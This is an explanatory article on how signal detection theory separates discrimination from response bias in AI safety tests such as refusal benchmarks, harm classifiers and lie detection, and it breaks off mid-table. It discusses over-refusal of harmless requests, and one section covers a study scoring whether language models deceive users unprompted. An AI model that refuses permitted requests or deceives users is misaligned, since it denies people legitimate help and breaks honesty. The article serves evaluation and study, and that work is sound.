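# Separating discrimination from response bias in AI safety evaluations

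## Why can a safety test score come from an answering habit?

Many safety evaluations of AI systems give each case one of two verdicts. A chatbot refuses a request or complies with it, a content filter labels a message harmful or harmless, and a lie detector labels a statement a lie or the truth. Testers compare a few hundred verdicts with the right answers and publish a percentage. That percentage depends on both discrimination, also called sensitivity, which is how well the system's answers separate the two kinds of case, and response bias, which is a tendency to favour one answer whatever the case. Psychologists have had a method for measuring the two separately, signal detection theory, since the 1950s, and people who evaluate language models have begun to use it.

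A filter that labels every message "harmful" scores 100% on a test that contains only harmful messages, even if it never reads them. Real benchmarks can also consist entirely of harmful prompts. *TRIDENT* (2025), a benchmark for language models in finance, medicine and law, has 2,635 such prompts and scores each response from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The paper notes that a model could get a near-perfect score by rejecting every query, without understanding professional ethics.

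This mistake is much older than language models. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) describes a person who studies 25 faces, then sees the same 25 again and says "yes" to each one. The person scores 100%, but may have an excellent memory or may be an amnesiac who says yes to any face. Adding 25 new faces to the test distinguishes the two, because the amnesiac's score drops to 50%. Wixted calls tests with only one sort of item "surprisingly common" even now. Most people and most AI systems fall somewhere between perfect memory and total amnesia, and for them a simple count of correct answers still depends partly on the answering habit, even when the test includes both sorts of item.

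### Four outcomes

When a test contains both positive and negative cases, each answer has one of four outcomes. One answer is labelled positive, usually the one that reports what the test is meant to detect, such as "harmful", "lie" or a refusal. A positive answer is a hit if the case is positive and a false alarm if the case is negative. A negative answer is a miss if the case is positive and a correct rejection if the case is negative.

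| Test | Hit | Miss | False alarm | Correct rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Refuses a harmful request | Complies with a harmful request | Refuses a harmless request | Complies with a harmless request |
| Content classification | Flags a harmful text | Passes a harmful text | Flags a harmless text | Passes a harmless text |
| Lie detection | Labels a lie a lie | Labels a lie the truth | Labels a truth a lie | Labels a truth the truth |
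| Self-report | Predicts a refusal, then refuses | Predicts compliance, then refuses | Predicts a refusal, then complies | Predicts compliance, then complies |
| Decision to act | Acts when it should | Holds back when it should act | Acts when it should not | Holds back when it should not act |

Researchers already use most of these mappings. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply the scheme to refusals. The self-report row follows *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), in which models predict their own refusals, and the last row follows *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which concerns when a model should act. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), writing for psychologists in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list lie detection among the theory's standard applications.

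The four boxes hold only two independent numbers. A model that refuses 84% of harmful requests complies with the other 16%, so the hit rate determines the miss rate, as the false-alarm rate does the correct-rejection rate. The hit rate (H) and the false-alarm rate (FA) therefore describe the whole performance. Medical researchers call the hit rate "sensitivity", but psychologists use that word for discrimination. In refusal tests, the false-alarm rate measures over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

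A new version of an AI model may refuse more harmful requests than the old one. Gupta and Tanwisuth give two possible reasons. The new version may be better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may refuse more requests of both kinds. In the second case, the rates of hits (harmful requests refused) and false alarms (harmless requests refused) rise together. Deciding how large a rise in false alarms cancels a given rise in hits requires a model of how the AI produces its answers.

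### Two bell curves and a threshold

Signal detection theory assumes that each case produces evidence inside the system, and that a single number can represent the strength of that evidence. In a refusal test, the number is the model's internal estimate of how harmful the request is. Harmful requests get higher estimates on average, but estimates vary from request to request. The estimate may be too high for a question about how to kill a frozen computer process, and too low for a request for a poison that the user presents as homework.

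When plotted, the evidence from harmless requests forms a hump. The evidence from harmful requests forms another hump further to the right, and the two overlap. The system refuses whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold on the horizontal axis. The hit rate is the share of the harmful hump to the right of the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the harmless hump to the right of it. Moving the threshold left raises both rates, and moving it right lowers both. The hit rate can rise while the false-alarm rate falls only if the humps overlap less.

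In the simplest version of the theory, called the equal-variance model, both humps are normal distributions (bell curves) with the same standard deviation. A tester can then use the two observed rates to calculate the distance between the curves and the position of the threshold, neither of which can be observed directly.

A function called z does this by turning a share into a distance. On a bell curve, z(p) is how many standard deviations above the mean a point must be to have a share p of the curve below it. Half of the curve lies below the mean, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies below a point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1. Similarly, z(0.98) is about 2.05. The function stretches the ends of the percentage scale, so the step from 84% to 98% covers about as much evidence as the step from 50% to 84%, even though it is less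 than half as large in percentage points.

Now put the mean of the harmless curve at 0, the mean of the harmful curve at a distance d' ("d-prime") to its right, and the threshold at a point k, all in standard deviations. The share of the harmless curve above k equals the share below −k, because the curve is symmetrical, so z(FA) = −k. The threshold lies d' − k below the mean of the harmful curve, so z(H) = d' − k. Subtract one from the other and k drops out:

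d' = z(H) − z(FA)

That is the measure of discrimination. It is 0 when the curves coincide and the system cannot tell the cases apart, and it grows as they separate. For response bias, the natural reference point is the spot midway between the curves, d'/2, where neither answer has an advantage. The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from that midpoint, k − d'/2, and the same two rates give it:

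c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

A c of 0 means that the system leans toward neither answer. A negative c means that it gives the positive answer on little evidence, and a positive c means that it does so only on strong evidence. Stanislaw and Todorov work through an example in which the curves are two standard deviations apart and the threshold is half a standard deviation above the lower mean. The hit rate is 93.32% and the false-alarm rate is 30.85%, and the formulas recover a d' of 2.00 and a c of −0.50 from those two rates.

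The sign of c depends on which answer the tester called positive. In a refusal study where refusing is the positive answer, a negative c means a lean towards refusing. If complying were the positive answer instead, c would change sign but d' would stay the same.

### Two models with nearly equal discrimination

Three imaginary models, A, B and C, each receive 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The figures for A and B are the ones Wixted uses for two people in the face-memory test. C is an added example that refuses nine requests in ten at random.

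| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Overall accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 16 | 84% | 1.99 | 0 |
| B | 98 | 50 | 74% | 2.05 | −1.03 |
| C | 90 | 90 | 50% | 0 | −1.28 |

A harmful-only test can measure only the first column of figures. On such a test, B scores highest by a wide margin, and C, whose answers don't depend on the requests, beats A. Overall accuracy puts A ten points ahead of B. Yet A and B tell harmful from harmless requests about equally well, and the gap of 0.06 in d' is far too small for a test of this size to detect. They differ in their criterion, the threshold for refusing. With B's criterion, A would refuse about 98 harmful requests and 51 harmless ones, and with A's criterion, B would refuse about 85 and 15.

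Overall accuracy is misleading here, even though it counts both kinds of error, because it depends on where a model's threshold sits. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, accuracy is highest when the threshold is midway between the curves, so B's tendency to refuse lowers its score. With nine harmful requests for every harmless one, B leads by 93% to 84%, though neither model has changed. Which model a company should deploy is a separate question, and depends on how common harmful requests are and how much harm each kind of error does.

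Simple corrections do not fix this problem. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate gives 0.68 for A and 0.48 for B. Dividing the hit rate by the false-alarm rate gives 5.25 for A and 1.96 for B. Both measures put A well ahead. Wixted argues that every such measure implies a theory of how the answers arise, and that researchers who choose percent correct to avoid theory have usually adopted one without noticing.

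According to Stanislaw and Todorov, d' is free of response bias only if both distributions are normal and have the same standard deviation. They consider the equal standard deviations especially doubtful, and testers cannot check either assumption from a single pair of rates. If either assumption fails, d' changes as the threshold moves. The formulas also fail when a rate is 0 or 1, as with the always-"harmful" filter, because z is infinite. In those cases, testers need to make a small correction to the counts.

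Results from language models need further care because the tester infers the evidence curves from behaviour. A model could internally represent a request as harmful and comply anyway, and the d' of its refusals would then understate how well it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth do not treat a change in either measure as direct evidence of a change in underlying safety capability, and that caution seems right. A d' calculated from refusals measures only refusal behaviour, but for a refusal benchmark it is still much more informative than the hit rate alone.

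### From radar screens to police line-ups

The idea that errors come from noise goes back to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that the same weight feels slightly different each time a person lifts it. The modern theory came out of military electronics. *John Swets*, a profile from the Association for Psychological Science, credits the psychologist with adapting it from the work of Second World War radar experts. A radar operator has to decide whether a blip on a noisy screen is a plane, and an operator who reports every blip will never miss a plane. According to Acoustics Today (2021), Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall worked out the mathematics of ideal detectors at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group in the 1950s. Spike Tanner, Swets and David Green then applied it to psychophysics, the study of how sensation relates to physical stimuli. Green and Swets's 1966 book,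 *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, became the standard reference.

Outside the laboratory, the right remedy for a problem often depends on whether the cause is poor discrimination or response bias. For example, factory inspectors tend to catch fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, this usually happens because their response bias changes, and the remedies that work for that would fail if the inspectors were losing their ability to see the faults.

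Sequential police line-ups looked better than simultaneous ones at least partly because they made witnesses more cautious. In a simultaneous line-up the witness sees all the faces together, while in a sequential one the witness sees them one at a time and answers yes or no to each. For years researchers compared the two procedures by dividing the hit rate (how often witnesses picked the guilty suspect) by the false-alarm rate (how often they picked an innocent suspect). Mickes, Flowe and Wixted, in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis of Eyewitness Memory* (2012), quote averages from a large review. Simultaneous line-ups had a hit rate of 0.52 and a false-alarm rate of 0.28, a ratio of 1.86, and sequential ones had rates of 0.44 and 0.15, a ratio of 2.93. Evidence of this sort led about 30% of US jurisdictions, along with Canada and the United Kingdom, to adopt some form of sequential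 line-up.

But this ratio rises whenever people become more cautious. Model A above has a ratio of about 5. Moving its threshold one standard deviation to the right raises the ratio above 20, although the model discriminates no better. *The Field of Eyewitness Memory Should Abandon Probative Value*, a 2012 commentary by Wixted and Mickes, discusses the problem behind the dispute, which is that procedures that reduce false identifications often reduce correct ones as well.

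Mickes and colleagues showed people a video of a laptop theft, gave each of them one kind of line-up, and asked how confident they were in any identification. In the online version, with 631 participants, counting every identification from the simultaneous line-up gave a hit rate of 0.530 and a false-alarm rate of 0.098. Counting only sequential identifications made with at least 60% confidence gave rates of 0.359 and 0.056. The ratio of hits to false alarms was higher for the sequential line-up, at 6.4 against 5.4. But d' was higher for the simultaneous one, at 1.37 against 1.23, using the plain yes/no formula, which only roughly fits a line-up of six faces. The researchers then made the simultaneous line-up about equally strict by counting only identifications made with at least 70% confidence. Its false-alarm rate fell to 0.057, about the same as the sequential figure, but its hit rate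 was still higher, at 0.432. A stricter confidence threshold could therefore reduce false identifications from the simultaneous line-up to about the sequential level while missing fewer culprits.

It remains doubtful how much better the simultaneous line-up is. The overall difference was statistically significant in the laboratory run of the experiment but not in the online one. Kaesler, Dunn and colleagues (2020), in *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?*, fitted a separate signal detection model to each procedure, pooled data from 10,913 participants, and found a difference in discrimination close to zero. Sequential line-ups made witnesses more cautious in the older studies and in their own experiment, but not in eight newer studies. Seale-Carlisle, Quigley-McBride and colleagues (2024), in *New insights on expert opinion about eyewitness memory research*, surveyed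 76 scientists and found them divided over which procedure to prefer. The case therefore shows that the ratio could never have established that sequential line-ups were better, but it doesn't show that they are worse.

In *ROC analysis of lineups obscures information*, Wells and colleagues object to the two-way table. A witness can pick the suspect, pick a filler (someone known to be innocent), or pick nobody. They argue that the last two responses each provide separate evidence that the suspect is innocent, which is lost when an analyst merges them into "no". Refusal tests merge responses in a similar way. A model can refuse, comply, ask what the user means, or give limited and safe help, but Gupta and Tanwisuth count everything except a refusal as a negative answer in their signal detection analysis. A model that responds to a dangerous request with a clarifying question therefore scores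 a miss, the same as one that provides the instructions.

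## What do ROC curves and forced-choice tests add to a single score?

One hit rate and one false-alarm rate show how a system behaves at one threshold. Predicting its behavior at other thresholds requires an assumption about how the evidence is distributed, and d' assumes two normal curves of equal width. Testers can replace much of that assumption with data by measuring the system at several thresholds and drawing an ROC curve, or by showing it two cases at once and asking which one is positive.

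*Measuring memory is harder than you think* (Brady, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a single pair of rates is misleading. Two imaginary people, Tim and John, each study 1,000 objects and then say "old" or "new" to those objects and to 1,000 new ones. Tim has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 50%, while John has 80% and 15%. John scores higher on d' (1.88 against 1.28), percent correct, hits minus false alarms, and hits divided by false alarms. But the example also specifies how familiar each object felt, on a scale from 1 to 6. If Tim says "old" only to objects at level 4 or above, his rates become 85% and 10%, both better than John's. Tim has the better memory, but every standard measure, including d', scores him lower because his original threshold was looser.

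### Moving the threshold

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. The table shows one system with a d' of 2 at five thresholds, from very strict to very loose. The last two columns are summary scores discussed below.

| Criterion (c) | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Youden's J | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
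| 2 | 0.1% | 16% | 0.16 | 58% |
| 1 | 2% | 50% | 0.48 | 74% |
| 0 | 16% | 84% | 0.68 | 84% |
| −1 | 50% | 98% | 0.48 | 74% |
| −2 | 84% | 99.9% | 0.16 | 58% |

On a graph, these points form an arc from the bottom left corner, where the system never gives the positive answer, to the top right, where it always does. A system that guesses falls on the diagonal between those corners. Better discrimination bends the arc towards the top left.

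Experimenters who study people can get points on an ROC curve by changing the rewards, the instructions or the share of positive cases from one block of trials to the next. Collecting confidence ratings takes less effort. Landy explains in the handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* that a five-step scale gives four points, because the analyst can draw the line between "no" and "yes" in four places. Tim's six levels give five points, with false-alarm rates of 2.5%, 5%, 10%, 50% and 75% and hit rates of 20%, 70%, 85%, 90% and 95%. The formula for d' gives values from 0.97 to 2.32 at those points, even though his memory is the same throughout.

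A language model can supply a finer scale if a tester can read the probability it gives to the word "harmful" for each text, because every distinct probability is a possible threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* uses log-probabilities in this way to check its own measure of how well models judge when to act. The measure correlated with the area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on the models' thresholds, at 0.70 and 0.81 on two outside benchmarks, QuestBench and When2Call. But a curve built from probabilities describes the information in those probabilities, and the model's actual refusals may depend on more or less of it.

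Kornbrot (2005), in *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice*, reports that discrimination measures generally stay constant when experimenters change people's incentives, but that measures calculated from ratings vary somewhat with the confidence level, which is a weakness of using ratings.

Pooling answers across prompts can also lower d' if the model's response bias differs between them. Suppose a model has a d' of 2 under two different prompts, with a c of 1 under one and −1 under the other. Pooling the answers gives a hit rate of 74%, a false-alarm rate of 26%, and a d' of only 1.28. Brady and colleagues describe the same effect in averages over people who use a confidence scale differently. Gupta and Tanwisuth avoid it across prompts by calculating d' for each family of prompts and averaging the results. They then use the equal-variance formula to draw each model's ROC curve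 from that average. The formula determines the curve's shape, so the shape isn't evidence that the two distributions are equally wide.

### The area under the curve, and what it leaves out

The area under the curve, AUC, summarises the whole arc. It is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In the equal-variance model

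AUC = Φ(d'/√2)

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a distance back into a share. A d' of 1 gives an AUC of 0.76, and a d' of 2 gives 0.92. Analysts can also calculate the area directly from the points without assuming bell curves. Kornbrot compared several families of measures on ratings from four people, after the psychologist J. D. Balakrishnan had argued that the standard measures were fatally flawed, and found the area-based ones the most consistent.

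AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't show how a system performs at the threshold it actually uses. All five rows of the table have an AUC of 0.92, but in a refusal test the last row would be a model that refuses 84% of harmless requests. AUC alone indicates how well a system could perform with a well-chosen threshold. A report also needs the hit rate and false-alarm rate at the threshold in use, because those are the rates users encounter.

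Testers can describe the bias at that point in more than one way. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* compares c with c divided by d', which expresses the bias relative to the distance between the curves. The divided version ranked the models almost exactly as the paper's own threshold measure did, with a rank correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.77 for plain c. A claim that one model is more biased than another can therefore depend on which version the tester picked.

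The hit rate minus the false-alarm rate is usually called Youden's J. This is the correction that put model A well ahead of model B although their d' was nearly equal. On the graph, J is the height of the operating point above the diagonal. Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate, and equals (1 + J)/2. Machine-learning papers often use it because, unlike plain accuracy, it doesn't depend on the proportion of positive cases in the test. But like J, it changes with the threshold. In the table, moving c from 0 to 1 lowers balanced accuracy from 84% to 74%. From that drop alone, a tester could not tell whether the threshold had moved by one standard deviation or d' had fallen from 2 to 1.28 with no bias.

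### When one kind of case varies more

Harmful requests may well vary more than harmless ones, since some are blatant and others are heavily disguised. Suppose the evidence from harmless requests has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the evidence from harmful requests has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. With the threshold at 0.5, the hit rate is 75%, the false-alarm rate is 31%, and the usual formula gives a d' of 1.17. Raising the threshold to 1.5 lowers the rates to 50% and 7% but raises the computed d' to 1.50. The model now refuses less often, but it is no better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. A tester with one pair of rates from before the change and one from after would mistakenly report better discrimination.

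An analyst can detect the problem by measuring several points on the ROC curve. Plotting z(H) against z(FA) gives a straight line, called the z-ROC, if the distributions are normal. Its slope, s, is the standard deviation of the negative cases divided by that of the positive cases. Equal standard deviations give a slope of 1, and this example gives 1/1.5, or 0.67. In studies of human recognition memory the slope is typically about 0.8, and the usual explanation is that people learn some items better than others. The analyst can't estimate the slope from one pair of rates, because a line of any slope can pass through a single point.

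Once the slope is known, a modified measure called d_a replaces d':

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(FA)]

The measure d_a divides the distance between the means by the root mean square of the two standard deviations. It doesn't depend on the threshold, so it is 1.18 at both thresholds here. The AUC is Φ(d_a/√2), or 0.80.

Unequal widths also make AUC a poorer guide for choosing between systems. An equal-variance system with a d' of 1.18 has the same AUC, 0.80, as the unequal-variance system. But if a company can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of harmless requests, the unequal-variance system catches 29% of the harmful ones and the equal-variance system catches 13%. At a false-alarm rate of 50%, the equal-variance system does better, catching 88% compared with 84%. One remedy, which Brady and colleagues mention, is to measure only the part of the area that covers acceptable false-alarm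 rates.

### Temperature in three small models

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested these assumptions on two small open language models trained to follow instructions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and one without that training, Llama-3-8B-Base. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. The positive cases were the questions a model got right, and the negative cases were those it got wrong. The evidence was the average log-probability of the words in the model's answer, so the study measured how well a model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

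Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each next word. At a low temperature it nearly always takes the most probable word, and at a high one it often takes others. Cacioli preregistered the prediction that temperature would act like a change of threshold, moving the criterion, c, without changing AUC. Instead, AUC rose with temperature for every model on both sets of questions. The increase from the lowest setting to the highest was 0.071 to 0.146, and the study had counted at most 0.016 as "no change". The criterion also rose, while accuracy fell. For the base model on TriviaQA, one of the question sets, AUC went from 0.751 to 0.857 and c from −2.51 to −1.43, as the share of correct answers dropped from 59.2% to 33.6%.

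Higher temperatures changed which answers the models gave, and so changed which trials counted as positive and negative. They also spread out the log-probabilities, which pulled right and wrong answers further apart. The models did not know more at these temperatures. In an experiment on people, paying participants to say "yes" more often doesn't change the pictures they are shown. Temperature was supposed to move the threshold in the same way, but it changed which trials were being compared and how far apart their scores were.

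Temperature would not act purely as a threshold even for a one-word verdict. A model that must answer "yes" or "no" gives each word a score, and the probability of "yes" depends on the difference between the scores divided by the temperature. When the scores are equal, the probability is one half at any temperature. Raising the temperature pulls every other probability towards one half, which adds noise to the answers and tends to lower d'. To move the threshold, a tester would add a constant to the score for "yes". Instructions may not move it reliably. Cacioli also tried prompts that asked for bold or cautious answers, and they did not produce graded shifts. The cautious prompt made the instruction-tuned models refuse 8% to 11% of questions, hardly moved c, and reduced d_a by 0.11 to 0.25.

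The slope of the z-ROC was below 1 in all 42 conditions (three models, two question sets, seven temperatures). It was mostly between 0.5 and 0.65 for the instruction-tuned models and about 0.8 for the base model. An equal-variance d' calculated from a single pair of rates would therefore shift with the threshold for all three models. It is much less clear that bell curves of unequal width are the right replacement, as the results on TriviaQA at a temperature of 1 suggest. The last column comes from a separate test in which the models picked the right answer from four options.

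| Model | AUC | d_a | c | z-ROC slope | Correct with four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.773 | 1.39 | −2.40 | 0.63 | 97.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.713 | 1.97 | −2.69 | 0.57 | 94.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.836 | 1.45 | −1.92 | 0.78 | 80.4% |

Mistral has the highest d_a (1.97) and the lowest AUC (0.713). If its evidence followed two bell curves, that d_a would imply an AUC of 0.92. For the base model, the two measures agree closely. Cacioli concludes from d_a that Mistral separates its right and wrong answers better than Llama-3-8B-Instruct and needs only a new threshold. AUC, which Cacioli calls the more robust measure, ranks them the other way round, so this conclusion looks unreliable. Cacioli's claim that instruction tuning mainly moves the criterion has the same weakness, because the two Llama models have nearly the same d_a but differ by 0.06 in AUC.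 The estimates of the curves' widths are also inconsistent. Besides the slopes, Cacioli fitted the ratio of the two standard deviations directly and got values below 1 for the instruction-tuned models and above 1 for the base model, although all the slopes are on the same side of 1.

Log-probability is also an awkward measure of evidence because it is higher for fluent wording as well as for true answers. Cacioli found that in most conditions it barely distinguished the answer key's correct answers from the models' own wrong answers. When the wrong answers were chosen at random, d_a was between 1.7 and 3.4. A human check found that the automatic marking had counted 30.1% of correct answers as wrong, which Cacioli argues lowers all the scores without changing their order. The result about temperature seems solid for these models, since it appeared in all six combinations of model and question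 set, but there is little reason to trust the exact values of d_a and c.

### Asking which of two

In a two-alternative forced-choice test, each trial pairs a positive case with a negative one, and the system must say which is which. For example, a tester might show a model two requests and ask which is harmful. A tendency to call requests harmful can't help the model, because it has to choose either the first or the second.

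Each case produces its own evidence, and the sensible rule is to pick the case with more. If the two amounts are independent and the curves have equal width, the difference between them has a mean of d' and a standard deviation of √2. The answer is right whenever the difference is above 0, so the proportion correct is Φ(d'/√2), and turning that round gives

d' = √2 · z(proportion correct)

The proportion correct on a forced-choice test equals the AUC. Landy shows that this holds for any pair of distributions, not only bell curves, because both are the chance that a random positive case outscores a random negative one. Brady and colleagues simulated the forced-choice test for Tim and John. Tim, who has the better memory, got 87.8% right, and John got 78.9%. The area under Tim's ROC curve, drawn by joining his five points and the corners with straight lines, is also 0.878. Brady and colleagues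 recommend forced choice as the default for memory researchers who only want to know which of two conditions is better, partly because switching from percent correct to d' can't change the order.

Percentages correct in forced-choice tests are not comparable with those in yes/no tests. A system with a d' of 2 gets 92% right in a two-option forced choice and at best 84% in a yes/no test with equal numbers of each case. Forced-choice tests are also uninformative when the choices are very easy. In Cacioli's four-option test, the instruction-tuned models scored so close to 100% that the comparison with d_a, which was the purpose of the test, was inconclusive.

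Forced-choice tests have their own response bias, a preference for one position. *Adaptive Choice Biases in Mice and Humans* describes such preferences as highly prevalent in both species, even where they reduce the chooser's rewards. Brady and colleagues cite a word-memory experiment in which people sometimes just judged whether the word on the left was old or new and ignored the other. Placing the positive case first on half of the trials stops the preference from raising the score, but the preference can still lower it. For example, a system with a d' of 2 that leans towards the first position might get 99% right when the positive case comes first and 66% when it comes second. Its average is 83%, which the formula converts to a d' of 1.33. To correct for the bias, the tester can treat "second" as the positive answer, calculate its hit rate and false-alarm rate, and divide z(H) − z(FA)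 by √2. This recovers the d' of 2.00, but only if the tester has kept the results for the two orders separate.

Like AUC, a forced-choice test measures how well a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but not its threshold for refusing. A model might pick the harmful request out of every pair and still comply with both when they arrive separately. A separate yes/no test is needed to measure which requests the model refuses.

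### Did the evidence move, or the rule?

Witt, Taylor and colleagues argue in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* that when c changes and d' does not, the evidence may have changed rather than the rule the system applies to it. They use the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer with outward-pointing tails at its ends than with inward-pointing ones. Suppose people judge whether lines of 7 cm and 5 cm are long or short, and the length they perceive varies around the true length with a standard deviation of 1.2 cm. They say "long" when a line looks longer than 6 cm. If the tails make both lines look 0.8 cm longer, the hit rate rises from 80% to 93% and the false-alarm rate from 20% to 43%. The two rates would be exactly the same if the tails didn't affect how long the lines look but people started saying "long" above 5.2 cm. In both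 cases d' stays at 1.67 and c goes from 0 to −0.67.

The reason is that c measures the distance from the threshold to the midpoint between the curves, and either the threshold or the midpoint can move. Colorado State University lists code for a 2016 erratum to the article, but this argument is arithmetic and doesn't depend on the article's simulations. Cacioli's study seems to contain a real example of the midpoint moving. The log-probability cut-offs stayed fixed across temperatures, so the shift in c would have come from a change in the evidence values, not from a stricter decision rule.

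Witt and colleagues allow one exception. If the negative trials contain nothing, such as a blank screen, distorted perception can shift only the positive curve, which changes d'. Most safety tests don't meet this condition, because a model can also overestimate the harmfulness of a harmless request. When a cautious system prompt raises refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, the model may be rating every request as more dangerous, or it may be refusing at a lower level of danger.

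Psychologists have since found ways to separate perceptual bias from a preference for one answer, all of which need more than one set of yes/no answers. Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner (2019), in *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making*, gave people the same perceptual task under two sets of instructions, which changed which answer went with what they saw. *Isomorphic decisional biases across perceptual tasks* describes a version in which people judge whether a striped patch is tilted clockwise or anticlockwise from a reference point at the top or the bottom of the screen. A bias in how the patch looks shifts the results in different directions for the two reference points, while a preference for one answer shifts them in the same direction. *Perceptual Bias in Motion Discrimination* also uses evidence other than the answers, treating a shift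 in c as perceptual because recordings of brain activity showed a matching asymmetry.

Both approaches could carry over to language models. A tester can ask whether a text is harmful on half of the trials and whether it is harmless on the other half. A model that favours the word "yes" will then call too many texts harmful under the first question and too many harmless under the second, while one that overestimates harm will call too many texts harmful under both. This test would not distinguish a model that overestimates harm from one that deliberately sets a low threshold for calling something harmful. To tell them apart, the tester would have to look at the model's internal activations and have good grounds for thinking that they measure harm on a fixed scale.

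## What makes a control good enough to reveal a bias?

Controls are extra trials on which an answering habit would give a different result from real discrimination. A matched control resembles the target case in everything except the property under test. Testers use several kinds of control, and each exposes a different bias. One kind reverses the question on half of the trials.

| Control | Example | What it can expose |
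|---|---|---|
| Neutral twin | A request to explain an event, paired with a request to defend it | A reaction to the topic or to alarming words |
| Unrelated question whose true answer is "no" | "Is Paris in Germany?" | A general habit of saying "yes" |
| Reversed question | "Is this harmless?" as well as "Is this harmful?" | A preference for the word "yes" or "no" |
| Swapped answer order | "No or yes?" as well as "Yes or no?" | A preference for the first or last option |
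| No-treatment trial | The same question without the image, hint or intervention under study | An answer the model would have given anyway |

Refusal tests need matching neutral requests because harmful requests tend to contain alarming words. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) pairs a request for a factual explanation with a request for advocacy that names the same event or institution, so a model can't get both right by reacting to the name. The paper also puts alarming words in innocent settings, such as "shoot" in a competitive game. When most of a test's requests are legitimate, the control has to be requests that should be refused, and *RefusalBench* (2026) adds 15. Researchers who alter a model's activations and ask it whether it notices anything also ask factual questions whose answer is "no", in case the alteration makes the model say "yes" to everything.

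### Cancelling a preference for "yes"

In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) used reversed questions to study whether models deceive people when nothing in the prompt encourages it. Each problem lists who can contact whom among several fictional people, and the model must say whether the first person can reach the last. The answer is "yes" in linked problems, where the chain is complete, and "no" in broken problems, where one link is missing. A model that does better on linked problems may be inventing missing links, or it may just favour the word "yes".

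The reversed form asks whether the first person *cannot* contact the last, which swaps the right answers. Wu and colleagues compare accuracy on linked and broken problems in each form:

R₁ = P("yes" | linked) / P("no" | broken)

R₂ = P("no" | linked, reversed) / P("yes" | broken, reversed)

Suppose that a tendency to see complete chains multiplies both ratios by s, and that a preference for the word "yes" multiplies R₁ by w. In R₂ the word "yes" is in the denominator, so the same preference divides R₂ by w. The geometric mean of the two ratios then removes it:

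√(R₁ × R₂) = √(sw × s/w) = s

For example, a model that gets 90% of linked problems and 60% of broken ones right has an R₁ of 1.5. If its accuracies in the reversed form are 60% and 90%, R₂ is 0.67 and s is 1, so a preference for "yes" explains the whole gap. If they stay at 90% and 60%, s is 1.5 and the model does favour complete chains. Wu and colleagues call the logarithm of s the "deceptive intention score".

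The cancellation is only approximate, because a preference for "yes" can barely raise an accuracy that is already close to 100%. In the equal-variance model, with a d' of 2 and a threshold half a standard deviation towards "the chain is complete", the score is 0.30 if there is no preference between the words. It rises to 0.43 if a preference for "yes" moves the threshold one standard deviation towards "yes" in each form. Averaging the criterion, c, over the two forms would remove the effect of the preference exactly in this model, provided that "the chain is complete" counts as the positive answer in both.

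The bias that remains after the correction is still a response bias, but it favours a conclusion instead of a word. Wu and colleagues accept that the corrected score can't separate a deliberate lie from a systematic mistake, so they add a "deceptive behaviour score", the probability that a model gets the long problem wrong and then correctly answers a shorter question about the same missing link. They again take the geometric mean of the two question forms. This is harder to justify here, because the new score is a probability, not a ratio that a word preference would multiply in one form and divide in the other. With ten people in the chain, o3-mini scored 0.000 on the original questions and 0.104 on the reversed ones. It contradicted itself on about one reversed problem in ten, but the combined score was 0.000 because a geometric mean is zero whenever either score is zero. Testers who combine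 two forms should also publish the score for each.

### Do models agree with whatever they are asked?

People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, a habit called acquiescence. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for it by asking questions about legal texts in several wordings. A neutral wording offered two options, such as "valid" and "void" for a contract clause. Other wordings asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether it disagreed.

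In English, replacing the neutral wording with a plain yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to the second option ("void") by 31% to 203%. Under the "disagree" wording, four of the five models said "no" more often than they had chosen the second option under the neutral wording. Braun concluded that the models lean towards "no" whether it signals agreement or disagreement. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

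The result for "disagree" doesn't support that conclusion. A model that answers "no" to the "disagree" question is choosing the first option, so its "no" answers should be compared with its first-option answers under the neutral wording. Braun instead compares Llama-3.1-8B's 1,390 "no" answers with the 479 times it chose the second option under the neutral wording, and reports a rise of 190%. A consistent model would have said "no" 2,915 times. The table converts Braun's English counts into percentages. The first three columns would be equal for a consistent model, and the last would be 50% for a model with no preference between the two words.

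| Model | Chose first option (neutral) | Said "yes" to "agree" | Said "no" to "disagree" | Average share of "yes" over "agree" and "disagree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
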